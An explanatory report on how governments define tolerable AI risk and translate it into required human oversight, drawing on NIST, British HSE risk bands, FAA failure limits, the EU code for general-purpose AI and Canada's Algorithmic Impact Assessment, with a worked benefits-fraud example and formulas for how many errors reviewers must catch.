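# How governments set acceptable AI risk and translate it into required levels of human oversight

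## What acceptable risk and human oversight mean in government

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort tax returns, check benefit claims, screen travellers and answer letters from the public. They also regulate how others, such as banks, hospitals and carmakers, use it. In both roles they have to decide how much harm to accept from a system, since every system makes errors, and how much control people should keep over it. Many disputed uses involve administrative decisions, which are decisions by public bodies that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a pension, refusing a visa or demanding repayment of a benefit. Officials also make mistakes in these decisions, but an AI system can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases before anyone notices.

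### Risk and error in an invented case

Suppose a benefits agency pays housing support on 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent or mistaken. The agency installs a system that checks every claim and stops payment on the ones it flags as suspect. In its first year the system flags 3,000 claims, and half of the flags are correct. The other 1,500 are false positives, which stop payments to people with valid claims. The system also misses 500 bad claims, which are false negatives.

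Likelihood is the chance that a harm occurs. For an honest claimant, the chance of a wrong flag is 1,500 in 98,000, or about 1.5% a year. Severity is how bad the harm is. A false negative costs the agency money, while a false positive may leave a family unable to pay the rent for six weeks. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. If the agency required stronger evidence before the system raised a flag, false positives would fall and false negatives would rise. Somebody would then have to judge how many missed frauds to accept in order to spare one family from being unable to pay the rent.

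The agency now has reviewers, officials who check the system's output, examine flagged claims before payments stop. They spot 1,200 of the 1,500 wrong flags and release the money. Their catch rate, the share of the system's harmful errors that they notice and correct, is 80% for false positives. It is zero for false negatives because they never see unflagged claims. The residual risk is the risk that remains once this and all other safeguards are in place. In this example, it is 300 wrongful suspensions and 500 missed bad claims a year. More bad claims would be missed if the reviewers also released some that the system had correctly flagged.

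Risk tolerance is the amount of harm, weighted by its likelihood, that a government is willing to accept from a use of AI. An acceptance criterion makes that tolerance specific by setting a test (a number, a level or a rule) that a system must pass. For example, if an agency has 98,000 honest claimants, and its AI system and human reviewers wrongly suspend 300 of them each year, the system passes a criterion of at most one wrongful suspension per 250 honest claimants, which allows 392. It fails a criterion of one per 500, which allows 196.

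### Tolerable and negligible risks

People can accept a risk because it is negligible, in which case nobody has to justify it, or because they want the benefit that comes with it. A risk tolerated for its benefit is still a real harm, and the case for bearing it lapses if the benefit shrinks or a cheap safeguard turns up. The people who bear it are often not the people who gain, as in the invented case, where taxpayers save money and 300 families go without theirs.

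Both ideas appear in the British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies that build, buy or run AI. Its scale of impacts begins with "negligible" effects, such as a delay of less than an hour in reaching a service. The toolkit also allows departments with an "open" attitude to risk to take on projects that could affect people's rights, provided that the benefits outweigh the risks and controls are in place. The line between the two ideas is easy to draw in the wrong place. A loss of £900 could at best be tolerable for a household on housing support, but the scale counts extra costs to citizens of less than £1,000 as negligible, and it is unclear whether that sum is per person or in total.

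Refusing all risk is seldom a solution. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort takes resources from worse dangers. An agency that switched off the hypothetical system would end the system's false positives, but would still have whatever errors its officials make without it.

### What the NIST framework leaves open

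NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary, and its chapter on framing risk states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST instead asks organisations to follow the criteria that their laws, sector or profession already have, and to define a reasonable tolerance where none exist. NIST reasons that acceptable risk depends heavily on the particular use and shifts as systems, policies and social norms change. It also concedes that in some settings, where nobody has yet worked out how to specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not be readily applicable.

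NIST comes closest to setting a fixed limit when it discusses unacceptable risk. It says that where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, an organisation should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk. NIST gives no numerical threshold for "severe" or "catastrophic".

NIST's *Map*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, gives more practical advice. It suggests that an organisation set a maximum risk tolerance, above which it will not deploy a system or will retire it early, and that it assign oversight resources to each level of tolerance. The organisation can consider the views of interested parties when deciding whether to go ahead, but the decision should be independent of their financial and reputational interests. If mapping the risks proves prohibitively difficult, the organisation may treat that as a reason not to proceed.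 This procedure is sensible, but a benefits agency that followed it would still have to choose its own figure, such as "one in 250".

In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", but the term applies regardless of how capable a system is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, explains in a framework for its examiners that "SI" covers the technologies that federal documents previously called AI. It cites an October 2026 executive order for the change.

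### The forms of human oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when needed to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so an official's presence alone is not evidence that oversight works. The usual forms of oversight differ mainly in when a person can act.

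| Form | When a person acts | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Before each decision takes effect | Make, approve, change or refuse the decision |
| Human on the loop | While the system acts by itself | Watch, interrupt, correct or switch off the system |
| Full automation | At no point before the decision takes effect | Nothing in the individual case until afterwards |
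| Review on appeal | After the decision, usually when the affected person objects | Confirm the decision, or overturn it and repair the harm |

With a human in the loop, the family in the invented case keeps its housing support unless an official agrees with the flag. With a human on the loop, the support stops as soon as the family is flagged. The person watching may notice that flags have doubled overnight and halt the system, but will probably miss a single odd case among thousands. Under full automation, all 1,500 wrong flags take effect.

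Full automation is often accompanied by review on appeal, which leaves the people harmed by errors to find them. Appeals help only those who know they can object and are able to, which is why the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has teams ask whether redress is accessible to everyone, including vulnerable people. Appeals also rarely reveal errors in a claimant's favour, because someone whose payment was wrongly stopped may appeal, but someone who was wrongly paid almost never will.

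Human review takes time, and the total grows with the number of decisions. If a proper check takes half an hour, reviewing the agency's 3,000 flags takes 1,500 hours a year, a little less than one full-time official's work. If the agency later lets the system decide all 100,000 claims and wants the same check on each, it needs 50,000 hours a year, or about thirty officials. The agency would then be tempted to keep human review but shorten each check.

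According to Gaube and colleagues, an effective reviewer also needs the right information, the ability to notice and interpret warning signs, and the authority, skill and willingness to act on them. The intervention must also be feasible in the time available. Without these conditions, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Even a well-equipped reviewer may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny.

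Some errors become visible only across many cases. If the system flags tenants in one district far more often than it should, each flag may still look reasonable to the official who reads it. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, which includes in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight, from systemic oversight, in which developers or analysts study results in bulk and redesign or retrain the system. They add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce legal and contractual duties. These other layers can prevent future errors, but they come too late to help a family whose rent is already overdue.

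### Setting a tolerance, assessing the system, attaching oversight

Every approach has to do these three things, even if they are unwritten, and the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* sets them out unusually plainly. Senior leaders first choose an appetite for risk on a five-level scale from "averse" to "eager", ideally with sign-off from the department's board. The project team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, multiplies the two, and compares the result with the appetite. Finally, the team chooses a treatment: avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to someone better placed to manage it, or accept it. At the "minimal" level, the second strictest, the toolkit names a human in the loop as an example of the significant steps a team must take against unfairness or harm to people.

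The risk score is simple to calculate, but it depends on which likelihood and which impact a team chooses to count. For example, the benefits system might wrongly stop an honest claimant's money for six weeks, at a cost to the household of £1,200. The likelihood for any one claimant is 1.5%, which scores 1 because the toolkit's lowest band covers everything under 5%. But it is almost certain to happen to at least one of the agency's claimants, which scores 5. The impact is "minor" (2) when measured by cost to the citizen and "catastrophic" (5) when measured by delay in access to a service, since that band starts at 24 hours. The same event can therefore score 2 or 25 overall. Teams may weight the different outcomes or take the highest, which narrows the range but doesn't settle whether to use the likelihood for one claimant or for the whole agency.

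After adding oversight, the agency must reassess the system, because oversight changes the residual risk. Without reviewers, the invented system wrongly suspends 1,500 people and fails the one-in-250 test. To bring the number down to 392, reviewers must catch about 74% of the wrong flags. The system passes if they catch 80%, but if they catch only 50%, it still wrongly suspends 750 people and fails, even though the agency's procedures are the same on paper. An agency that relies on human review to meet its criterion is claiming that its reviewers catch enough wrong flags, and it can measure whether they do.

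The OCC advises its examiners that controls and direct human oversight could increase with the consequences of failure, so the level of oversight need not depend on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following program with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Governments have taken five main approaches to these steps. The first sets a numerical limit on harm, and a system passes if the evidence indicates that its rate of deaths, injuries or wrong decisions is below that limit. The second sorts uses into risk levels, each with set safeguards, through either a scored questionnaire, as with Canada's impact levels, or a list of high-risk uses, as in EU law and US federal policy. The third reserves certain decisions for people, however well a machine performs. The fourth compares the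 system with the officials it would assist or replace, and allows automation that makes fewer or less harmful errors at lower cost. The fifth makes the agency answerable for the results and lets it design the oversight, so that the blame does not fall on individual reviewers.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

US agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The count includes planned, trial and retired uses but leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. Some of the growth reflects fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began to list research projects. Agencies classed about 12% of the total as high-impact, the category that must meet minimum risk management practices.

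The work AI systems do has also changed. Earlier systems mostly produced a score or a draft for an official to use, while an AI agent carries out a whole task through a series of actions. An agent handling a housing claim might look up income records, write to an employer, calculate an overpayment and stop the benefit. A rule that a person must approve each decision then has to define which of these actions count as decisions. If the official sees only the last action, the earlier ones go unchecked unless someone reopens them. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible where several agents work together.

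Some officials already want to give up the older model of keeping a person in the loop. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said his department no longer has the resources for it. He wants the tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a good risk management framework. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping people in the loop. He compared using AI to handing a child a gun, because whoever does it is still responsible for the consequences. An official from the National Institutes of Health said his institution has a fairly high tolerance for risk because it is a research body.

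## Setting a numerical limit on harm

Anyone with the figures can check whether harm exceeds a numerical limit, such as one wrongful suspension a year per 250 honest claimants. Nobody can do this when an official describes his institution's tolerance for risk only as fairly high. Regulators of factories, nuclear power stations and aircraft have used numerical limits for decades, mostly on the risk of death, and some researchers want governments to set them for AI.

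### Why state a number

The best reason to set a numerical limit is that it fixes the standard before the results come in. Once an organisation has paid for a system, the people who run it have a motive to find its error rate acceptable, whatever it turns out to be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes this point about AI companies, which have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight. It also applies to a government department whose minister has already announced the savings expected from a system.

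A numerical limit also lets an agency choose how to meet it. To keep wrongful suspensions below 392 a year, an agency can retrain its system, demand stronger evidence before it flags a claim, or hire better reviewers. If the rule required only human oversight, the agency could comply without preventing any harm. An agency that measures several risks in the same unit, such as households harmed or pounds lost, can also spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm.

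Every AI system in use has some error rate, and whoever keeps it running has accepted that rate, even if they never state a limit. AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, proposes sorting advanced AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with set safeguards for each tier (AIGI, 2025). It argues that naming an unacceptable level of harm forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

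### Britain's three bands

The best-known numerical limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. According to HSE, Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published guidelines for nuclear power in 1988 and later extended the approach to every hazard it regulates. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three bands.

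| Band | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops unless someone can reduce the risk, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | From 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 1,000,000 | From 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 1,000,000 | The employer reduces the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
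| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The regulator usually asks for nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

The limit is ten times stricter for the public, on whom others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society". The lower threshold of one in a million is very small compared with the background risk of death, which HSE puts at about one in a hundred a year, averaged over a lifetime.

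A cap on each person's risk does not rule out a rare disaster that kills many people at once, so HSE has a separate criterion for major industrial sites. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from a decision by ministers that the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames was just tolerable after improvements.

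HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,400 for construction workers and 1 in 14,600 for workers in mining and quarrying, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the pressure to improve comes from the duty, which applies below the limit, to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the meaning of "reasonably practicable" from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer must therefore still take a precaution when they only somewhat outweigh the risk.

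The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the regulator's view by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, expresses the test as a formula. An employer can treat a measure as not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor", which is at least 1 and can be higher depending on the circumstances. The duty covers health and safety, not benefit payments, but the same arithmetic can be applied to them. Suppose another reviewer would cost the invented benefits agency £40,000 a year and prevent 30 wrongful suspensions costing £1,200 each. The benefit is £36,000, so the ratio is about 1.1. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the hire, but a disproportion factor of 2 would require it.

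A fixed limit alone gives an agency no reason to improve once it meets the limit, but the ALARP duty does. According to Koessler and colleagues, critics call the duty vague and say it leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. The duty is indeed vague, because someone has to choose the disproportion factor and put a price on the harm.

These figures do not transfer easily to public administration. HSE offers them as guidelines to be used with common sense, and only for a narrow class of risks, mainly death. There is no published figure for the tolerable yearly risk of wrongly losing a pension. The framework is still current. In June 2025, HSE said it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

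### One in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has a much stricter figure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large aircraft, sets limits for "failure conditions", the states that faults can put an aircraft in. A catastrophic one would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and its average probability should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limit is one in ten million where a small number of passengers might die or suffer serious injury, and one in 100,000 where the worst result is physical distress and possibly some injuries.

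British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from their experience certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a target of one in ten million for all such faults combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them. The inputs were rough, but the FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed to these figures and to fail-safe principles have been acceptably safe in service.

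The same division matters to a government that runs many AI systems. If ten systems each just meet a limit of 500 harmful errors, the public suffers 5,000. US regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three combined (Koessler et al.). A government could likewise set one total for a department and let the department divide it among its systems.

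The FAA treats meeting the numerical limit as some evidence that a design is safe, but not necessarily enough. Aviation regulators also prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Complex systems may have too many possible states to test them all, so manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a disciplined check of requirements, design and implementation that is more rigorous when the possible harm is greater. An AI system that reads free text from the public would be at least as hard to test exhaustively.

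In these calculations, the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a warning and can respond without excessive workload, the analysis may assume that the response succeeds, which amounts to a catch rate of 100%. That assumption would be reckless in a benefits office. It would also be unnecessary, because reviewers handle thousands of similar claims and an agency can count the errors they miss, whereas pilots seldom face any particular emergency.

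### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models, which people can use for anything from drafting letters to planning cyberattacks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could base the thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies that had set thresholds by then had based them on capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

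A risk threshold limits harm directly. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold does not show how much harm a company is prepared to accept, because a model that can give dangerous instructions may still add little risk if few people want to misuse it or other defences would stop them. Koessler and colleagues also discuss compute thresholds, which depend on the amount of computation used in training, but consider them useful only as a first filter for models that need a closer look.

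Koessler and colleagues propose using a limit on risk to set limits on capability. A company first decides how much risk is too much. It then maps the ways a model could cause harm, works out the capability at which the risk would cross the limit, and chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Day to day, the company tests for the capability because it can measure that far more reliably than the risk. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds.

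The EU leaves that choice largely to developers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models. For each risk, a developer normally defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for errors in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and it must justify that finding in a report to the Commission's AI Office before the model goes on the market.

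This is an acceptance criterion, but a developer can satisfy the code without stating a probability of harm, since its estimates may be qualitative scores such as "moderate" or "critical". Two developers could also set different thresholds for acceptable risk. The regulator can influence these choices by challenging the developer's justification. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

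Even so, the code requires more of companies than some had offered. A Future of Life Institute (2025) comparison of developers' safety frameworks found that xAI's did not explicitly define how the company decides whether to deploy a model. It said instead that the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. The institute found no published framework for several other developers. The code also requires companies to decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before they are about to release a model, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes as another improvement.

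The experts who led the drafting expected the code to change. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to explore thresholds based on factors other than computing power for deciding which models the rules cover.

### How many errors reviewers must catch

When a public body makes many similar decisions, a numerical limit on harm also determines how well human oversight has to work. Let N be the number of decisions a year and e the share in which the system makes a harmful error. Reviewers check a share f of the decisions and correct a share c of the harmful errors among those they check. The government will tolerate at most T harmful errors a year.

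The system makes N × e harmful errors. Reviewers see a share f of them and correct a share c of those, so they remove f × c of the total and leave the rest. The system meets the limit if:

N × e × (1 − f × c) ≤ T

Rearranged, the condition for the reviewers is f × c ≥ 1 − T ÷ (N × e).

A system that makes 1,000,000 decisions a year with a harmful error rate of 0.5% makes 5,000 harmful errors. To meet a limit of 500 a year, reviewers must remove 4,500 of them, so the share of decisions they check multiplied by the share of errors they catch in those decisions (f × c) must be at least 0.9. Reviewers who check every decision must therefore catch 90% of the errors. Even perfect reviewers cannot meet the limit if they check a random sample of less than 90% of decisions.

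Suppose the reviewers catch only 60% of harmful errors. Reviewing every decision then leaves 2,000 harmful errors, four times the limit, and more review of the same quality will not help. The agency would have to improve the reviewers or the system. To meet the limit with these reviewers, the system's error rate would have to fall to 0.125%, a quarter of its present level.

| Catch rate, with every decision reviewed | Errors left if the system errs in 0.5% of decisions | Highest system error rate that meets the limit of 500 |
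|---|---|---|
| 0% (or no review) | 5,000 | 0.05% |
| 60% | 2,000 | 0.125% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 90% | 500 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 250 | 1% |

The top row supports full automation under this approach, because a system that errs in no more than 0.05% of decisions meets the limit without any reviewers. By contrast, a rule that requires human review without specifying c could leave anywhere from zero to 5,000 errors.

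The FAA uses the same kind of multiplication when a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which may already have happened unnoticed. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that this hidden fault is present, the other part may fail no more than about once in a million flight hours, because the product must be one in a billion. If the other part fails ten times as often, the hidden fault must be a tenth as likely. Better detection can therefore make up for a less reliable component, as better reviewers can for a less accurate system.

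The condition depends on several assumptions, and the most generous is that reviewers introduce no errors. If they check all 1,000,000 decisions and change one in every 2,000 correct ones, they create about 500 new harmful errors, which uses up the entire limit. An agency therefore has to count the harm that reviewers add as well as the harm they prevent.

It also assumes that the reviewed decisions contain a proportionate share of the errors. An agency that can tell which cases are risky may need fewer reviews. If a quarter of the decisions contain 95% of the harmful errors, reviewers can check that quarter alone, and f, the share of errors that reach them, becomes 0.95. They then need to catch about 95% of the errors they see. At half an hour per check, reviewing a quarter of a million decisions instead of a million would reduce the staff needed from about 300 full-time officials to about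 75.

Multiplying the two rates is safe only if c applies to the errors this system makes. The FAA warns that failures that look independent may share a cause, and it expects specific studies to check for this. In a benefits office, the system and the reviewer may rely on the same faulty income record. A reviewer who spots nine in ten planted typing mistakes might then miss nearly every error caused by that record.

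Finally, the formula treats all harmful errors as equally bad, assumes that reviewers correct them before any harm occurs, and predicts only an average. A system expected to make 500 errors a year would exceed 500 in about half the years. The excess would usually be small if errors were unrelated, but one faulty software update could produce thousands of errors in a week. A prudent agency would aim well below its limit and be able to stop the system quickly.

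### Rights, rare harms and averages

One objection is that some wrongs should not be treated as quantities. A refugee whom a system wrongly refuses has suffered an injustice, even if 99.95% of the system's decisions were correct. Limits on total harm face this objection because they let many good results obscure one person's loss. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds draw most strongly on the principle of utility, which concerns general welfare more than individual liberties.

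But a number can also protect a right. HSE bases its upper limits on individual risk on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. If someone's risk is above the limit, the benefits to others do not normally excuse it. An agency could limit both total harm and individual risk, for instance by allowing at most 500 harmful errors in total and no claimant more than a one in 1,000 chance of suffering one. Limits on errors can protect people from wrong outcomes, but they cannot protect a right to a hearing or an explanation, which a system can violate while reaching the correct result every time. The law has to protect such rights by a rule.

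The lack of data on rare harms is a more practical difficulty. If a test of n cases produces no failures, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. An agency could show that a system's harmful error rate is below 0.125% by carefully auditing 2,400 decisions and finding no such error. A system that only just meets the limit would need a much larger audit, since 2,400 of its decisions would contain about three harmful errors on average. Showing by testing alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure.

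Aviation engineers get round this by estimating the failure rates of parts and combining them, which works only if they understand how the parts behave. This is harder for frontier AI because, according to Koessler and colleagues, there are few past incidents, the reasons models fail are poorly understood, and companies know their models while governments hold the intelligence on likely attackers. A company that cannot launch a product if its risk estimate is too high can exploit that uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that separate assessors judge each step towards a harm, such as acquiring a biological agent and then releasing it.

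The objection is therefore strong against a strict numerical rule for AI catastrophes, but it is weak against one for routine administrative decisions, which produce plenty of data. Even established industries set very different limits where data are thin. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country.

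Averages can also hide who bears the harm. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas across the whole population of Great Britain was about one in 1.5 million, within the broadly acceptable band. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, and their tenants, who were often young, faced a higher risk than average. HSE took enforcement action where appropriate and publicised the need for yearly checks, even though the average risk was low.

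The same thing could happen under the limit of 500. Suppose 50,000 of the million decisions concern disabled claimants, and 400 of the 500 remaining errors fall on them. Their error rate is 0.8%, about 76 times the rate for everyone else, and the system still passes. The agency can prevent this by setting limits for groups as well as for the total. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities already have to meet stricter risk thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. If the agency applied its overall rate of 0.05% to each group, the limit for disabled claimants would be 25 errors, and the system would fail. To apply such a limit, the agency would have to record which claimants belong to the group and audit enough of their cases to detect a rate that low.

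## Scoring each system to find the oversight it needs

Some governments ask agencies to score or rate a system while they are still designing it, before it has decided any cases and has an error rate to compare with a limit. Agencies base the score or rating on what they already know, which is what the system will decide, whose data it will use and how hard a wrong decision would be to reverse. Canada goes furthest, because there the score determines whether a person must make the final decision.

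### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system, and must publish the results. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. It comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central office that writes management rules for federal departments.

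| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, effects on people with disabilities |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do and who built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs and keeps learning in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of administrative decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are |
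| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted, and when |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from that score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% or more.

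Suppose the housing agency in the invented case were Canadian and its fraud system had a raw score of 90. That is 53% of 169, so the system is at Level III, and an official must make the final decision to stop a payment. Raising its mitigation score from 61 to 62 would lower the system's score to 76.5, or 45%, and move it to Level II, where it may stop payments without anyone's involvement. The agency's reviewers, who catch 80% of the system's wrong flags, would then be optional.

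The deduction can move a system from Level III to Level II only if the system's raw score is between 51% and about 59%, so the highest-scoring Level III systems stay at Level III. It can also move a system from Level IV to Level III if the raw score is no higher than about 88%.

The deduction is based on the reasonable idea that oversight should depend on the residual risk, but it is 15% whichever safeguards earn it. A department could skip consultation, lose all 10 points for it, and still qualify with 62 of the other 67. It could also earn much of the deduction through privacy measures, which do nothing to stop the system from refusing an eligible claimant.

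Adding the points together creates a second problem, because a low score for data risks can offset a high score for serious harm to people. A system with the maximum 60 points for its impact and type of decision, and none for anything else, would score about 36% and land in Level II. A system with no points in those two areas and the maximum everywhere else would score 64% and land in Level III, even if it barely affected anyone. Real systems fall between these extremes.

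The rule for missing information is also lopsided. A team that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unconfirmed safeguard earns nothing, but on risk questions it gives teams a lower risk score for knowing less. If the housing agency could not answer risk questions worth 6 of its 90 points, it would score 84, just under 50%, and drop to Level II without any mitigation. The Secretariat requires a second assessment before launch, when the team should know more.

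### What each level requires

An appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the requirements for each level. The table gives the main requirements from the 2023 text, with a row for the approval ranks the Secretariat proposed in November 2024.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The system may decide without direct human involvement | As Level I | A person makes the final decision, with specific points for intervention before it | As Level III |
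| Outside peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate (2023) | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Approval to operate (2024 proposal) | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

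A deputy head is a department's most senior official, and an assistant deputy minister is a senior official who runs one of its programs. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. Under the 2023 text, the housing agency's one extra mitigation point would also remove the need for anyone to approve the system.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the line between Levels II and III and described the human role on each side more fully. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would also review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and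 better testing among the changes. Under the Secretariat's 2026 guidance on the questionnaire, human involvement still increases with the impact level.

These rules are a minimum. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) often keeps an officer involved when it automates part of a decision. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software approves the eligibility of routine visitor visa applications from overseas, then an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision. For some emergency travel applications from Ukrainians, the software also gave the final approval.

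Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 proposal sets a maximum error rate or a minimum catch rate, so a department with a Level III system can comply no matter how few errors its officials catch. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian legislators that departments had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet", but that nobody had developed one, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

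The 2024 proposal would at least produce some useful data, since departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and the occasions when officials overrode the system. Departments couldn't calculate the share of errors that officials catch from the number of overrides alone, because it leaves out the errors nobody noticed. To estimate those, they would have to audit a sample of the decisions that officials did not override.

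### Systems that only assist officials

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes systems that summarise a client's file, estimate the probability of fraud or recommend an option. US federal policy is narrower because it requires its minimum practices only for high-impact uses.

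The broad scope makes sense because a summary can in practice determine the outcome of a case. If it omits a letter explaining a gap in someone's income, the officer may refuse the claim without seeing that evidence.

The directive covers simple rule-based software as well as AI, but only where the software replaces or assists judgment. It covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that points people to government websites. It also excludes spam filters, cost calculations and a program that applies a legal minimum age of 18.

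About 97 federal institutions must comply. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that set it up, so a large share of the decisions that affect Canadians' money falls outside the scheme. National security systems are also exempt, although the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. For this reason, IRCC's electronic travel authorization, which automatically gives final approval to some applications, has no assessment.

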